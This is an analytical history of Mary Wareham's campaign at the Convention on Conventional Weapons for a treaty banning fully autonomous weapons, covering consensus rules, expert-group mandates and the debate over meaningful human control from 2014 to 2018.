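# Mary Wareham's advocacy at the Convention on Conventional Weapons, 2014–2021

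## The convention, its consensus rule and Wareham's role

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand who works for Human Rights Watch. From October 2012 to March 2021 she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty against weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. She campaigned mainly at the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose member states meet at the United Nations in Geneva and have discussed autonomous weapons there since May 2014.

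CCW members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects. When they took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, the treaty had 117 parties. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), these included six countries already advanced in developing such weapons: the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Any of the six could block a ban. Wareham, who had no vote, had to move the members from discussing the weapons to negotiating a prohibition.

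### The demand and its terms

On 14 November 2013, Wareham delivered the *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (2013) to the CCW's annual meeting, calling for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" that would bar all states from developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. A preemptive ban prohibits a weapon before it enters service. "Fully autonomous weapon" is the campaign's term, and "killer robot" its nickname, for a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2016) explained that people are "in" or "on" the loop of today's weapons but would be out of the loop of a fully autonomous one. The ban would therefore not cover a drone with a remote pilot. Human Rights Watch (2013) described achieving the ban through an international treaty together with national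 laws and other measures.

Diplomats at the CCW used another name, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and never agreed what it covered. In 2014, France and the United States thought it was too early to attempt a definition, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The lack of an agreed definition left each government some room to treat its own projects as outside the category under discussion.

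Alongside the ban, the campaign promoted a positive standard, "meaningful human control", which requires that a person control the selection of targets and each attack in more than a nominal way. The campaign took the phrase from one of its members, the British NGO Article 36, and the United States resisted it throughout the expert meetings. The NGO shares its name with a provision of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check the legality of any new weapon they develop or acquire, which diplomats call an Article 36 review.

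The Martens Clause explains how a weapon that no treaty mentions can still raise a legal problem. A version of the clause appears in the preamble of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980). In cases that no agreement covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners took the last phrase literally. Reaching Critical Will's *Start International Talks on Killer Robots* argued that governments should count public reactions to the weapons as evidence of what the public conscience dictates. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, or WILPF, a campaign member.) But the clause names no weapon and sets no test for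 establishing what the public conscience dictates, so it supports the case for a prohibition but is a weak substitute for one.

### How the convention works

The main text of the CCW bans no particular weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes a framework of general provisions, on matters such as joining the treaty and adding to it, with separate protocols that contain the actual prohibitions and restrictions. There are five:

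- Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Amended Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV prohibits blinding lasers.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions.

Article 4 requires a state to accept at least two protocols when it joins and allows it to decline the others. The sixth protocol that Wareham wanted would have bound only the states that accepted it.

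Article 8 of the convention sets out how to add a protocol. Any party may propose one on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties agrees, with a minimum of eighteen, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. The conference "may agree" on a protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

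The word "consensus" does not occur in the 1980 text, and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to Article 8. In practice the parties take agreement to mean that nobody objects, and the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains that all of them must agree to a new protocol. A majority can therefore call a conference but cannot make it adopt anything, and a single government can block a protocol that it would not have had to join.

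Before states adopt a protocol, work on a new weapon usually passes through several kinds of meeting. The least formal is the informal meeting of experts, where diplomats listen to invited specialists and exchange views. The chair writes a summary on his or her personal responsibility, so no state has to endorse it. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the formal version. Despite its name, it is open to NGOs and to every interested state, whether or not that state is party to the convention, and the UN translates its key documents into the official languages. Wareham argued in her *Report on Activities* (2016) that a GGE also creates an expectation of a concrete outcome.

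The annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, the legal name for the states that have joined, oversees the experts. It sets the mandate, the agreed text that fixes what a group may do, for how long and to what end. A mandate may be to negotiate a new protocol or only to study a problem, as the United Nations explains, and most of Wareham's work in Geneva concerned the difference between those two options. Every five years or so, a larger Review Conference replaces the annual meeting. The Review Conference of December 2016 created the expert group on autonomous weapons, gave it ten days in 2017 and told it to report to that year's annual meeting, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Each of these decisions needs a new consensus, so a government can slow the work by holding out for fewer days or a weaker verb in the mandate.

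### The decision of November 2013

The consensus rule was at its most favourable in the CCW's first decision on autonomous weapons. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on the weapons to the Human Rights Council, and twenty states responded. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that wanted the CCW to take up the topic. In October, sixteen states supported this at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. France chaired the CCW's annual meeting that year, and on Monday 11 November its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a draft mandate for a three-day informal meeting of experts. States had until Friday to accept it.

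*CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013), written for Reaching Critical Will, describes the negotiations over the mandate. India asked to add the words "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the convention, and they were added. China, Russia and Belarus asked for different dates. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies". Israel and the United States refused, and China then suggested covering "existing" technologies as well. Neither change went into the text. Cuba and China could each have held up the whole mandate over this, but neither did.

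During the week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots knew of no state that planned to object, but its *Seize the opportunity for action* warned that a single objection could still prevent adoption. No state objected, and at 4:47 p.m. on Friday, 15 November, the parties adopted a report that included the mandate. The mandate instructed the chair to convene a four-day informal meeting in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report on it under his own responsibility.

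Gandenberger lists about thirty delegations that had spoken in favour. Russia is not among them, but it did not need to speak, because the consensus rule treats silence as agreement. To avoid objections, the text committed states only to "discuss" the questions. It did not mention a ban, negotiations or any conclusion they would have to share, so a government hostile to new law conceded nothing by letting it through.

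Wareham had nevertheless backed the draft. In her speech the day before its adoption, she called it the beginning of a process that could lead to a sixth protocol. She remarked that one often hears the phrase "step-by-step" at the UN in Geneva, but said delegates should see this mandate as "the first step on to a ladder" and urged them to "climb high". After the decision, the campaign asked states to return in November 2014 and agree to begin negotiating a ban treaty. That request was also subject to the consensus rule, which, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) told reporters before the next annual meeting, "requires that no single nation object to further talks".

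### What an NGO can do in the room

NGOs have few rights under the written rules. Rule 49 of the 2006 draft allows them to attend public meetings, submit papers at their own cost, and speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Plenary sessions are normally public, though states can close them, for instance to negotiate a proposal. Working groups generally meet in private. NGOs are observers and take no part in decisions, so only states can block consensus by objecting.

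In practice, campaigners had more room to take part. At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, the campaign had a seat and its first CCW nameplate. It brought 40 people from a dozen member organisations. Wareham spoke for the coalition at the beginning and the end, and eight member NGOs also made statements. The campaign held four side events, one a day, and by Wareham's count each drew more than 100 delegates. WILPF gave every delegation a printed daily bulletin. These activities could give a hesitant diplomat arguments or make a government's position public. They could also show other states who was blocking progress, which is almost the only way an observer can put pressure on a state that uses its veto.

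NGO access to CCW meetings depended on states' permission. In November 2015 the United Kingdom objected to campaign representatives attending an informal consultation, and they had to leave. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots maintained that NGOs had attended all CCW sessions since 1995, including off-the-record ones, and reported that the British ambassador later acknowledged the exclusion set no precedent. More recent events suggest the practice was fragile. Reaching Critical Will reported from the 2023 annual meeting that states settled the expert group's new mandate behind closed doors. Varella (2024) recounts in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, and the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting in informal mode.

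### Wareham and the earlier bans

Wareham had done similar work for sixteen years before she took on the task. Her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Mary Wareham*, begins with a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament. In 1996 and 1997 she helped Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with Williams. From 1998 to 2006 she was senior advocate in the arms division of Human Rights Watch, where she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. She then worked until 2008 for Oxfam New Zealand, where she contributed to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

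She was advocacy director of the same arms division from 2012 to 2024. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence in October 2012, and that they agreed to found the campaign. They held a conference for NGOs in London on 22 April 2013 and launched the coalition publicly the next day. Wareham wrote the *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The coalition had 44 member organisations in 22 countries when she addressed the CCW that November and, by her own figures, 172 in 62 countries when she left.

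As coordinator, she led the campaign's delegations to Geneva, kept in regular contact with the chair and the UN disarmament office between sessions, and wrote up the meetings afterwards. Her reports record who spoke and what they asked for, based on notes by her, colleagues at Human Rights Watch and their Harvard law students, and WILPF. They are detailed but written by a participant. The 2014 report describes the opening statements of Australia, Canada, Russia, Spain and the United States as "relatively weak", a judgement by the campaign's own standards. It also gives attendance as 87 states on one page and 86 on another.

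Wareham stopped coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in March 2021, when she moved back to New Zealand. According to her foreword to the campaign's *Annual Report 2020* (2022), its staff took over leadership and representation under the guidance of Article 36. She stayed at Human Rights Watch. She had addressed the CCW as coordinator in 2013, but no longer held that position at the Review Conference in December 2021.

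Wareham and her colleagues argued from three earlier bans. Their favourite was Protocol IV, by which CCW states outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them. It showed that the CCW could prohibit a weapon in advance under its consensus rule, and Simon-Michel cited it from the chair in May 2014. But it is a narrower precedent than the campaign's use of it suggests. Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, while Wareham was asking states to give up development and production too, for a class of weapons they had not managed to define.

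Her campaign also drew on the precedent of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, both negotiated outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's First Review Conference amended Protocol II without banning antipersonnel mines. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs credits the amended text with real restrictions, including a ban on undetectable mines, but campaigners thought it feeble. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate on their own, in what became known as the Ottawa Process, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After the Third Review Conference failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started the Oslo Process, which led to a separate convention in 2008. Wareham called the CCW a "useful incubator" for both efforts.

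Neither process gave an unwilling state a veto, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The campaign backed talks in the CCW but kept such a process in mind as an alternative, and in 2016 it was already willing to name a move to another forum as one route to a ban.

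## Winning a formal expert group, 2014–2016

Wareham hoped that the first informal expert meeting, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, would be the last. On the opening day, she told delegates that her coalition expected them to return in November and create a formal Group of Governmental Experts "with a view to negotiations". In her closing statement, she suggested "perhaps four weeks instead of four days" for the next round. Human Rights Watch (2014) made a similar request in its own name and added that the negotiations should end in a preemptive prohibition.

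In November 2014 states agreed to five more days of informal talks. In May no government had opposed further talks, but India wanted to keep the existing mandate, and China and Russia would not give their positions before the annual meeting. At that meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the Russian representative Vladimir Yermakov doubted that states could usefully regulate a "virtual technology" with no working models. The campaign complained that the schedule lacked urgency.

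### The case against a ban

Two roboticists had debated the ban in front of delegates on the first afternoon. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued against it, saying that humans are the weakest point in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing. He said well-designed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers and save civilian lives. He called a ban premature but, according to Wareham, supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

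Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign member, replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. The law also requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Sharkey said that this has no formula and takes an experienced commander's judgement. He added that the weapons would spread, and that nobody could predict how rival systems would behave when they met. Jody Williams, the Nobel laureate from the landmine campaign, asked when the arms industry had ever built a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties.

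Sharkey's point about telling civilians from combatants holds only while the technical limits behind it remain, and Arkin had already made his case conditional on overcoming them. The arguments about proliferation and unpredictable interaction are stronger because they would apply even to a machine that identified its targets well. Neither man could show how such weapons would perform in a real war.

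In 2015, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States made a more modest case against new law, pointing to Article 36 reviews, the national legal checks on new weapons. Two invited lawyers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, told the meeting that existing law was sufficient and that states should concentrate on these reviews. The United States proposed a document on good review practice as an interim step.

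Wareham had welcomed discussion of the reviews in 2014 but said they would not be enough. The following year, the NGO Article 36 gave three reasons: few states carry them out, those that do disclose little, and their standards differ. China, which was not an ally of the campaign, asked why states had bothered with the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if national reviews were adequate. India asked when a gradually upgraded weapon becomes a new one that needs a review. Even a well-conducted review only tests a weapon against existing law, so it cannot settle whether the law should change.

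### Lists of states and lists of speakers

Between meetings, Wareham kept a list of every government that had spoken publicly on the subject, with the date of its first statement. The list grew from 48 states in May 2014 to 78 by the end of 2016. She also kept a shorter list of those that had called for a ban. Governments paid attention to how campaigners described them. In 2014 a Chinese delegate objected that NGOs had called his country "hesitant" about the original mandate, and in April 2016 Chile's representative told the campaign to "put us on the list" of ban supporters.

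The attendance figures for the expert meetings below come from Wareham, and those for December 2016 come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). All counts of ban supporters are the campaign's.

| Meeting | States attending | States calling for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, May 2014 | 87 | 5 |
| Experts, April 2015 | 90 | 8 |
| Experts, April 2016 | 94 | 14 |
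| Review Conference, December 2016 | 89 parties and about a dozen observers | 19 |

Outside counts are slightly lower. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley 2015) gives 88 countries for the second meeting. Just Security, an American online journal of security law, found that only 16 of the 19 ban supporters were parties to the treaty, about 13 per cent of the membership. The other three, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, could speak at meetings but had no part in consensus decisions. Twelve of the 16 were Latin American. None of the six countries that the campaign had identified as developing such weapons was on the list of supporters, so the list's growth showed wider support but did not remove any likely veto.

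Campaigners had more direct success with the choice of speakers. All 18 experts at the 2014 meeting were men, and both Norway and Williams complained. Women from the campaign's delegation met during the week to discuss a response, and Article 36 began a list of men who promised to refuse invitations to all-male panels. In January 2015 the campaign wrote to the new chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, met him, and gave him an eight-page list of women qualified to speak. Ten of his 30 speakers that April were women, as were 12 of 34 the next year. (Wareham's 2016 report also gives the share for that year as 42 per cent, but 12 of 34 is 35 per cent.) The chair invited the experts himself, so the request didn't need any government's approval.

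In both 2015 and 2016 the campaign held three side events during the week, met delegations privately and briefed journalists accredited to the UN. There was no webcast in 2015, so campaigners posted a running account of the debate on Twitter.

### Does a duty of human control amount to a ban?

In the opening debate of April 2015, by Wareham's count, 18 states showed interest in "meaningful human control", while only three called for a ban. In her report on that meeting, Wareham argued that "the result is the same" whether states accept a negative obligation to refrain, through a ban, or a positive obligation to keep a person in charge, through a requirement of meaningful human control.

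The argument depends on how the campaign defined a fully autonomous weapon. If it is one that operates without meaningful human control, then armed forces that always keep such control will never use one. This reasoning works for use, but not obviously for development and production, which the campaign also wanted to outlaw. A state could build a weapon able to find and attack targets on its own, store it, and promise that a person would supervise it in battle.

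In April 2016 the Netherlands announced that it did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but that it could not support a moratorium either. It promised to review the policy in five years. This position would be hard to explain if requiring meaningful human control were equivalent to a ban, since a moratorium is weaker than a ban. It makes sense if the requirement applies only to deployment and still allows research and development. The United Kingdom had also committed in 2014 to meaningful human control over all its weapons, but it still opposed a prohibition.

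Missile-defence systems pose a different difficulty. In *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, Wareham (2016) classed automated defences as "precursors" that fall outside the category of fully autonomous weapons, because a person remains in or on the loop. In the same speech, she called for meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions "in each individual attack". But an officer on a warship might switch a missile-defence system to automatic, set the area and the kinds of object it may fire at, and watch the screen. The software would then select an approaching missile and fire within seconds unless the officer intervened, so the officer would make no separate decision to fire at each missile.

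On a strict reading, then, the duty of control would forbid a defence that the ban allows. On a looser reading, setting the limits and holding a veto count as control. The ban and the duty then both allow the warship's defence, but they might also allow a supervised machine that attacks people, provided that someone has a button to stop it.

Matthew Waxman of Columbia University warned in 2014 that the standard could cast doubt on many weapons already in service. The Czech Republic said that it could accept a ban on machines that search for and destroy targets with no human in the loop, but not a ban on air defence. The British delegation acknowledged in 2015 that a few of its defensive systems had an automatic mode, but stressed that a person always set the parameters. According to Just Security, roughly thirty countries had made or used weapons since 1980 that could select and engage targets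 by themselves.

At the 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 broke meaningful control down into predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, timely human judgement and action, and a framework for accountability. A system that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea for a short time would meet these criteria much better than a machine searching a city for fighters. But the criteria are matters of degree, so negotiators would still have to decide how much control is enough.

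France twice called the concept "too vague" in 2015 and suggested that predictability might be a more promising subject. India said its doubts had deepened. Even Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, admitted that the term confused it. Wareham gave the campaign's answer in Moscow the following year. She said that treaty negotiators settle definitions last, after deciding whether to prohibit a weapon or only restrict it, and that a general concept was enough to start with. That order of work is reasonable, but it means a government must begin negotiating before it knows which of its own weapons are at risk.

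The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Defense Department policy that neither encouraged nor prohibited autonomous weapons. Its delegates thought "control" might be read too narrowly, leaving out the judgements people make when they design, test, buy and deploy a weapon. But if judgement at those earlier stages is sufficient, a weapon may later choose its own target, which the campaign's demand for human control over each attack would rule out. In April 2016 states settled on "appropriate human involvement", which Biontino described as a rapprochement between the two sides. The disagreement remained, because either side could read its own view into the phrase.

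### Another informal week, with a power to recommend

By then Wareham had tried a second time to secure a formal group. At the annual meeting of November 2015, her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW Annual Meeting* asked states to do more than "tread water". She wanted the group to meet in 2016 and prepare the ground for a negotiating mandate, which the Review Conference could adopt that December. In her view, the negotiations should take a year or two.

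At least a dozen states had supported a formal group in April, but France and India wanted to renew the existing mandate, and the United Kingdom favoured another informal meeting. The result was five more informal days in April 2016. Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided, won agreement on one new element, that participants could "agree by consensus on recommendations" for the Review Conference. This meeting could therefore send the conference a proposal that states had already accepted, not just a chair's summary.

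Biontino needed four drafts and more than four hours of informal consultations to reach an agreed text. In the first consultation, Wareham asked for clear language on human control. The agreed text said that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts, which would look for a working definition and explore "possible recommendations on options". The campaign supported the group but wanted it to start drafting a protocol. A proposal for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018 had wide support, but states put off deciding how much time to allot.

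Russia did not block the recommendations, but it called formal talks premature because states did not yet agree on what they were discussing. According to Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), the Russian delegation also warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

### Russia's objection and the Moscow trip

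When states met from 31 August to 2 September to prepare for the Review Conference, Russia again called a formal group premature. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) describes widespread support for the group, and Wareham counted more than thirty states in favour. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch, she reminded delegates of the six-week proposal and said that campaigners would spend the autumn working in national capitals, including Moscow.

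She spoke there on 29 September, at a conference of the PIR Center, a Russian security research institute. She answered the complaint about definitions and recalled that Russia itself had said in 2013 that such machines could undermine the international legal order. She conceded that a formal group might raise expectations of an outcome but saw "no harm and many benefits in this modest step forward". She repeated the campaign's warning that it might turn to another forum.

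The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* describes Wareham's visit and then reports that "Russia relented" at the Review Conference. The order of events is right, but that does not establish that the speech changed Russia's position. Russia was still raising concerns throughout the conference week in December, more than two months after the visit, and Just Security writes that the group remained in doubt until the Friday afternoon. Russia then abstained, which let the decision pass. *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* (Abramson, 2017) records only that Russia did not block it. Neither Just Security nor Abramson mentions the visit or gives Russia's reason for the change.

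Other explanations fit at least as well. Russia was the only state that had explicitly refused, so blocking the group would have isolated it. The group's first tasks included a working definition, which Russia had said was missing, and its mandate was limited to discussion, as Russia had insisted in April. The evidence supports saying only that the visit may have helped slightly, by showing Russian officials and experts that the campaign took their objection seriously.

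On 16 December 2016 the Review Conference created the group and, as Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* notes, gave it ten days in 2017, compared with the roughly fifteen days a year that six weeks over two years would have meant. The ten days were planned as two separate weeks, the first of which never took place. The campaign called the allocation the "bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress". Writing for Reaching Critical Will, a member of the campaign, Acheson (2016) was harsher, saying in *CCW Report, Vol. 4, No. 6* that states had taken the smallest steps possible on every issue before them.

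The campaign made one unexpected gain at the conference. In a position paper, China questioned whether existing law was adequate and supported a new legally binding instrument, citing the ban on blinding lasers. No other permanent member of the Security Council had gone so far. France, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the formal group but wanted it to focus on transparency and good practice in weapons reviews.

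Wareham had first asked for a formal expert group in May 2014. The group was set up two and a half years later, but without the purpose she had wanted. It could only recommend options that every party agreed to, whereas the expert group that produced the CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, had authority to negotiate.

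## Seeking a mandate to negotiate a treaty, 2017–2018

The new expert group lost the first of its two weeks of meetings in 2017 because of unpaid dues. States had scheduled that week for April, or August if the money came late. The April meeting did not take place, and on 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador due to chair that year's annual meeting, cancelled the August one too. Schmitt (2017), in *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks*, reported that this halved the year's talks. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), Brazil owed 86 per cent of the outstanding contributions to four disarmament treaties, including the CCW, and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010.

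Wareham responded by warning that if the CCW could not act, states "must find other ways to maintain the momentum toward a ban", and she suggested national laws and a new treaty. Her campaign also pressed the debtors to pay. Her *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany's Informal Event*, delivered in August at an event hosted by Biontino, drew on an open letter from more than 100 founders and directors of robotics and artificial intelligence companies. The signatories regretted that the group had not met and urged states to "double their efforts" in November. In the passages Wareham quoted, they asked states to protect people from the weapons but did not ask for a ban. Wareham noted that many of them had demanded one in a 2015 letter. She argued that the new letter should count as support for that demand, because its signatories raised multiple concerns and called for preventive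 action by the CCW. That is a fair reading for those who signed both letters, but less so for the others, since restrictions short of a ban could also be preventive.

Brazil, the state most responsible for the lost session, paid its arrears at the end of September. The campaign's appeals may have helped, though Rowland had also warned debtors several times. When the group finally met in November, Brazil called for a ban, which was also the campaign's aim.

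### The sessions of November 2017 and April 2018

Wareham (2017) called 2017 "a lost year thus far" in her October *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, UN First Committee*. She told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that listing the options should not take long, since there were only three real outcomes: a protocol banning the weapons, a protocol restricting them, or no new protocol. She asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018 to prepare for negotiations. The campaign wanted states to agree a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018 and finish a protocol by the end of 2019.

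Eighty-six countries attended the session of 13–17 November. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, called for negotiations on new law. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which would not be legally binding, and an accompanying code of conduct. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed discussing even political commitments. The group recommended meeting for another ten days under its existing mandate, and the annual meeting agreed a week later.

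Wareham reported "mixed success" in getting more time. Few states had argued for more than two weeks of meetings, mainly because of the cost. She was more satisfied that the mandate still required states to look at options and that three more countries had called for a ban, which brought her list of supporters of a ban to 22. After the campaign complained about the lost year, the officials responsible for the 2018 meetings moved the first session from April to February. Three weeks later the group's chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, moved it back to April after checking what rooms and money were available.

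Before the April session, Wareham met Gill and Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian ambassador who would chair the next annual meeting. The CCW does not accept working papers from NGOs, so the campaign wrote a briefing note urging governments to resist any measure short of a binding instrument. The CCW website linked to the note. In its closing statement at the end of the week, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the campaign repeated the request to begin negotiations in November and finish them by the end of 2019.

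The session of 9–13 April took no formal decisions, but Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. China's support was much narrower than the campaign's demand. When campaigners asked, its delegation said that it wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development or production. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen add in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* that China's proposal covered only weapons with five characteristics, one of which was that nobody could stop an attack after activation. Wareham marked China with an asterisk but kept it in the total.

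In her report on the April session, Wareham found "significant convergence on the urgent need to negotiate new international law", but the lists at the back of the report show only 32 states in favour of new law and about a dozen against, out of 85 that had ever spoken on the subject. The campaign's later claim that a majority wanted a treaty depends on counting members of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group as supporters because both groups had made joint statements in favour. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but was not among the 32. Wareham recognised the difference between a group's statement and a member's own position, since she invited members of the two groups to confirm their support in national statements.

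Agreement on human control was much broader, though still vague. Almost every state that spoke wanted to keep it in some form. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces Gill's list of the wording that delegations had used. The list has four verbs such as "maintaining", six qualifiers such as "meaningful", and eight nouns ranging from "control" to "participation", which together allow 192 different phrases.

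### August 2018: refusing a mandate and weakening a text

The session of 27–31 August had to recommend what the group should do in 2019. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* on 29 August, Wareham (2018) asked the group to recommend a mandate to negotiate a ban treaty. She said that requests for more time to explore the problem "increasingly sound like excuses", and rejected codes of conduct and "meek political declarations" as too weak.

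Austria, Brazil and Chile had already drafted a mandate that would have set up an expert group to negotiate a binding instrument ensuring "meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany offered a smaller change, under which the group would keep its ten days but work towards agreed options for an "Outcome Document". France and Germany, supported by several other European states, still wanted a political declaration.

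The United States rejected all of these options. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, told the meeting that day that a treaty, a political declaration and a code of conduct were all premature. "We cannot support a mandate to enter into such negotiations," he said (Klare 2018, *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*). Russia took the same position. That evening, Gill circulated a draft that recommended ten more days under the existing mandate (Acheson 2018, *New law needed now*). With two days of the session left, the American and Russian objections had already kept a negotiating mandate out of the draft.

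Israel and South Korea also opposed any new instrument. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, adds Australia and holds these five states responsible for the result, as does the campaign. Australia's role is less clear than the others' because Acheson had listed it five days earlier among the supporters of a political declaration, and Klare names only the other four.

The final report avoids the question of a mandate by recording every proposal without choosing one. It describes a binding instrument, a political declaration and better application of existing law, notes the view that no further legal measures are needed, and recommends ten days of meetings on the same terms as before. The wording proposed by Austria, Brazil and Chile appears in an annex, which Gill wrote under his own responsibility. The part that states adopted describes their proposal without naming them or using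 the word "meaningful".

States can also block progress without refusing a mandate, by weakening the report so that the process continues but produces less. Negotiations over the report lasted until 1:15 on Saturday morning, and Boulanin and colleagues describe the result as much slimmer than Gill's original. Russia and the United States argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to both ethics and human rights, but the adopted conclusions mention only ethics.

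The campaign's allies could also use the consensus rule. Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the conclusions, which included a set of draft principles, to mention the possible benefits of the weapons. Brazil, Chile, Cuba and other Latin American states refused. Noel Sharkey told the *Independent* that Cuba "would not accept any wording that even hinted" at benefits (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018, *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*). The word "benefits" does not appear in the adopted conclusions, although Gill mentioned benefits in his annex.

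Wareham blamed countries such as the United States and Russia for the outcome and said it was "time to start laying down some rules now", according to the news report *Group: US, Russia block consensus at 'killer robots' meeting* (2018). In her foreword to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), she complained that weak decisions result when "a single state or small group of states abuses consensus" to frustrate the majority. Her description fits the refusal of a mandate but leaves out the states that had no settled position. Boulanin and colleagues found that a number of governments still wanted to study the issue before formal negotiations, so removing the veto would not by itself have shown how many were ready for a treaty.

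### The case against negotiations

Russia and the United States did not want to negotiate before the group had a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem. Yet in November 2017 the United States had said that it was premature even to develop a definition, according to Common Dreams' *'These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction'*. Together, these positions delayed negotiations until states finished a task that the United States did not want to start. Campaigners called the missing definition a pretext. They proposed defining the weapons as systems that operate without meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. Wareham repeated that negotiators were best placed to settle what such control requires.

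Still, an artillery weapon presented to the group in 2018 shows that the difficulty was real. Its crew chooses an area to fire into. The warhead carries two anti-tank munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. If a munition detects a target, it attacks; otherwise it destroys itself. Nobody can intervene after the munitions are released. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Because no person chooses which tank to attack, the campaign's definition could cover the weapon, depending on how much control counts as meaningful. A government that owned one had reason to ask whether it was covered before agreeing to negotiate.

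Opponents also maintained that existing law was sufficient. Acheson summarises the American and Russian position as "apply and comply", meaning that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and states should obey them. Ayman Sorour of the NGO Protection replied that some of the governments making this argument had violated those laws in recent wars, such as those in Syria and Yemen. His point weakens their assurances, but it is also a problem for the campaign, because a government that breaks existing rules may break new ones. A colleague of Wareham's at Human Rights Watch gave a legal answer based on the Martens Clause, arguing that letting machines decide whom to kill would violate the principles of humanity because machines cannot feel compassion or understand the value of a life.

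Many governments had said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and that they would not acquire them. In November 2017 Wareham replied, in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW meeting*, that such policies can "expire, be overridden, and replaced". In April 2018 she added that no measure short of new international law would be effective, binding or lasting. This is a good reason to prefer a treaty to a policy statement or a political declaration. It is a weaker argument against governments that wanted to keep the option of building the weapons, since for them a treaty's permanence was a drawback.

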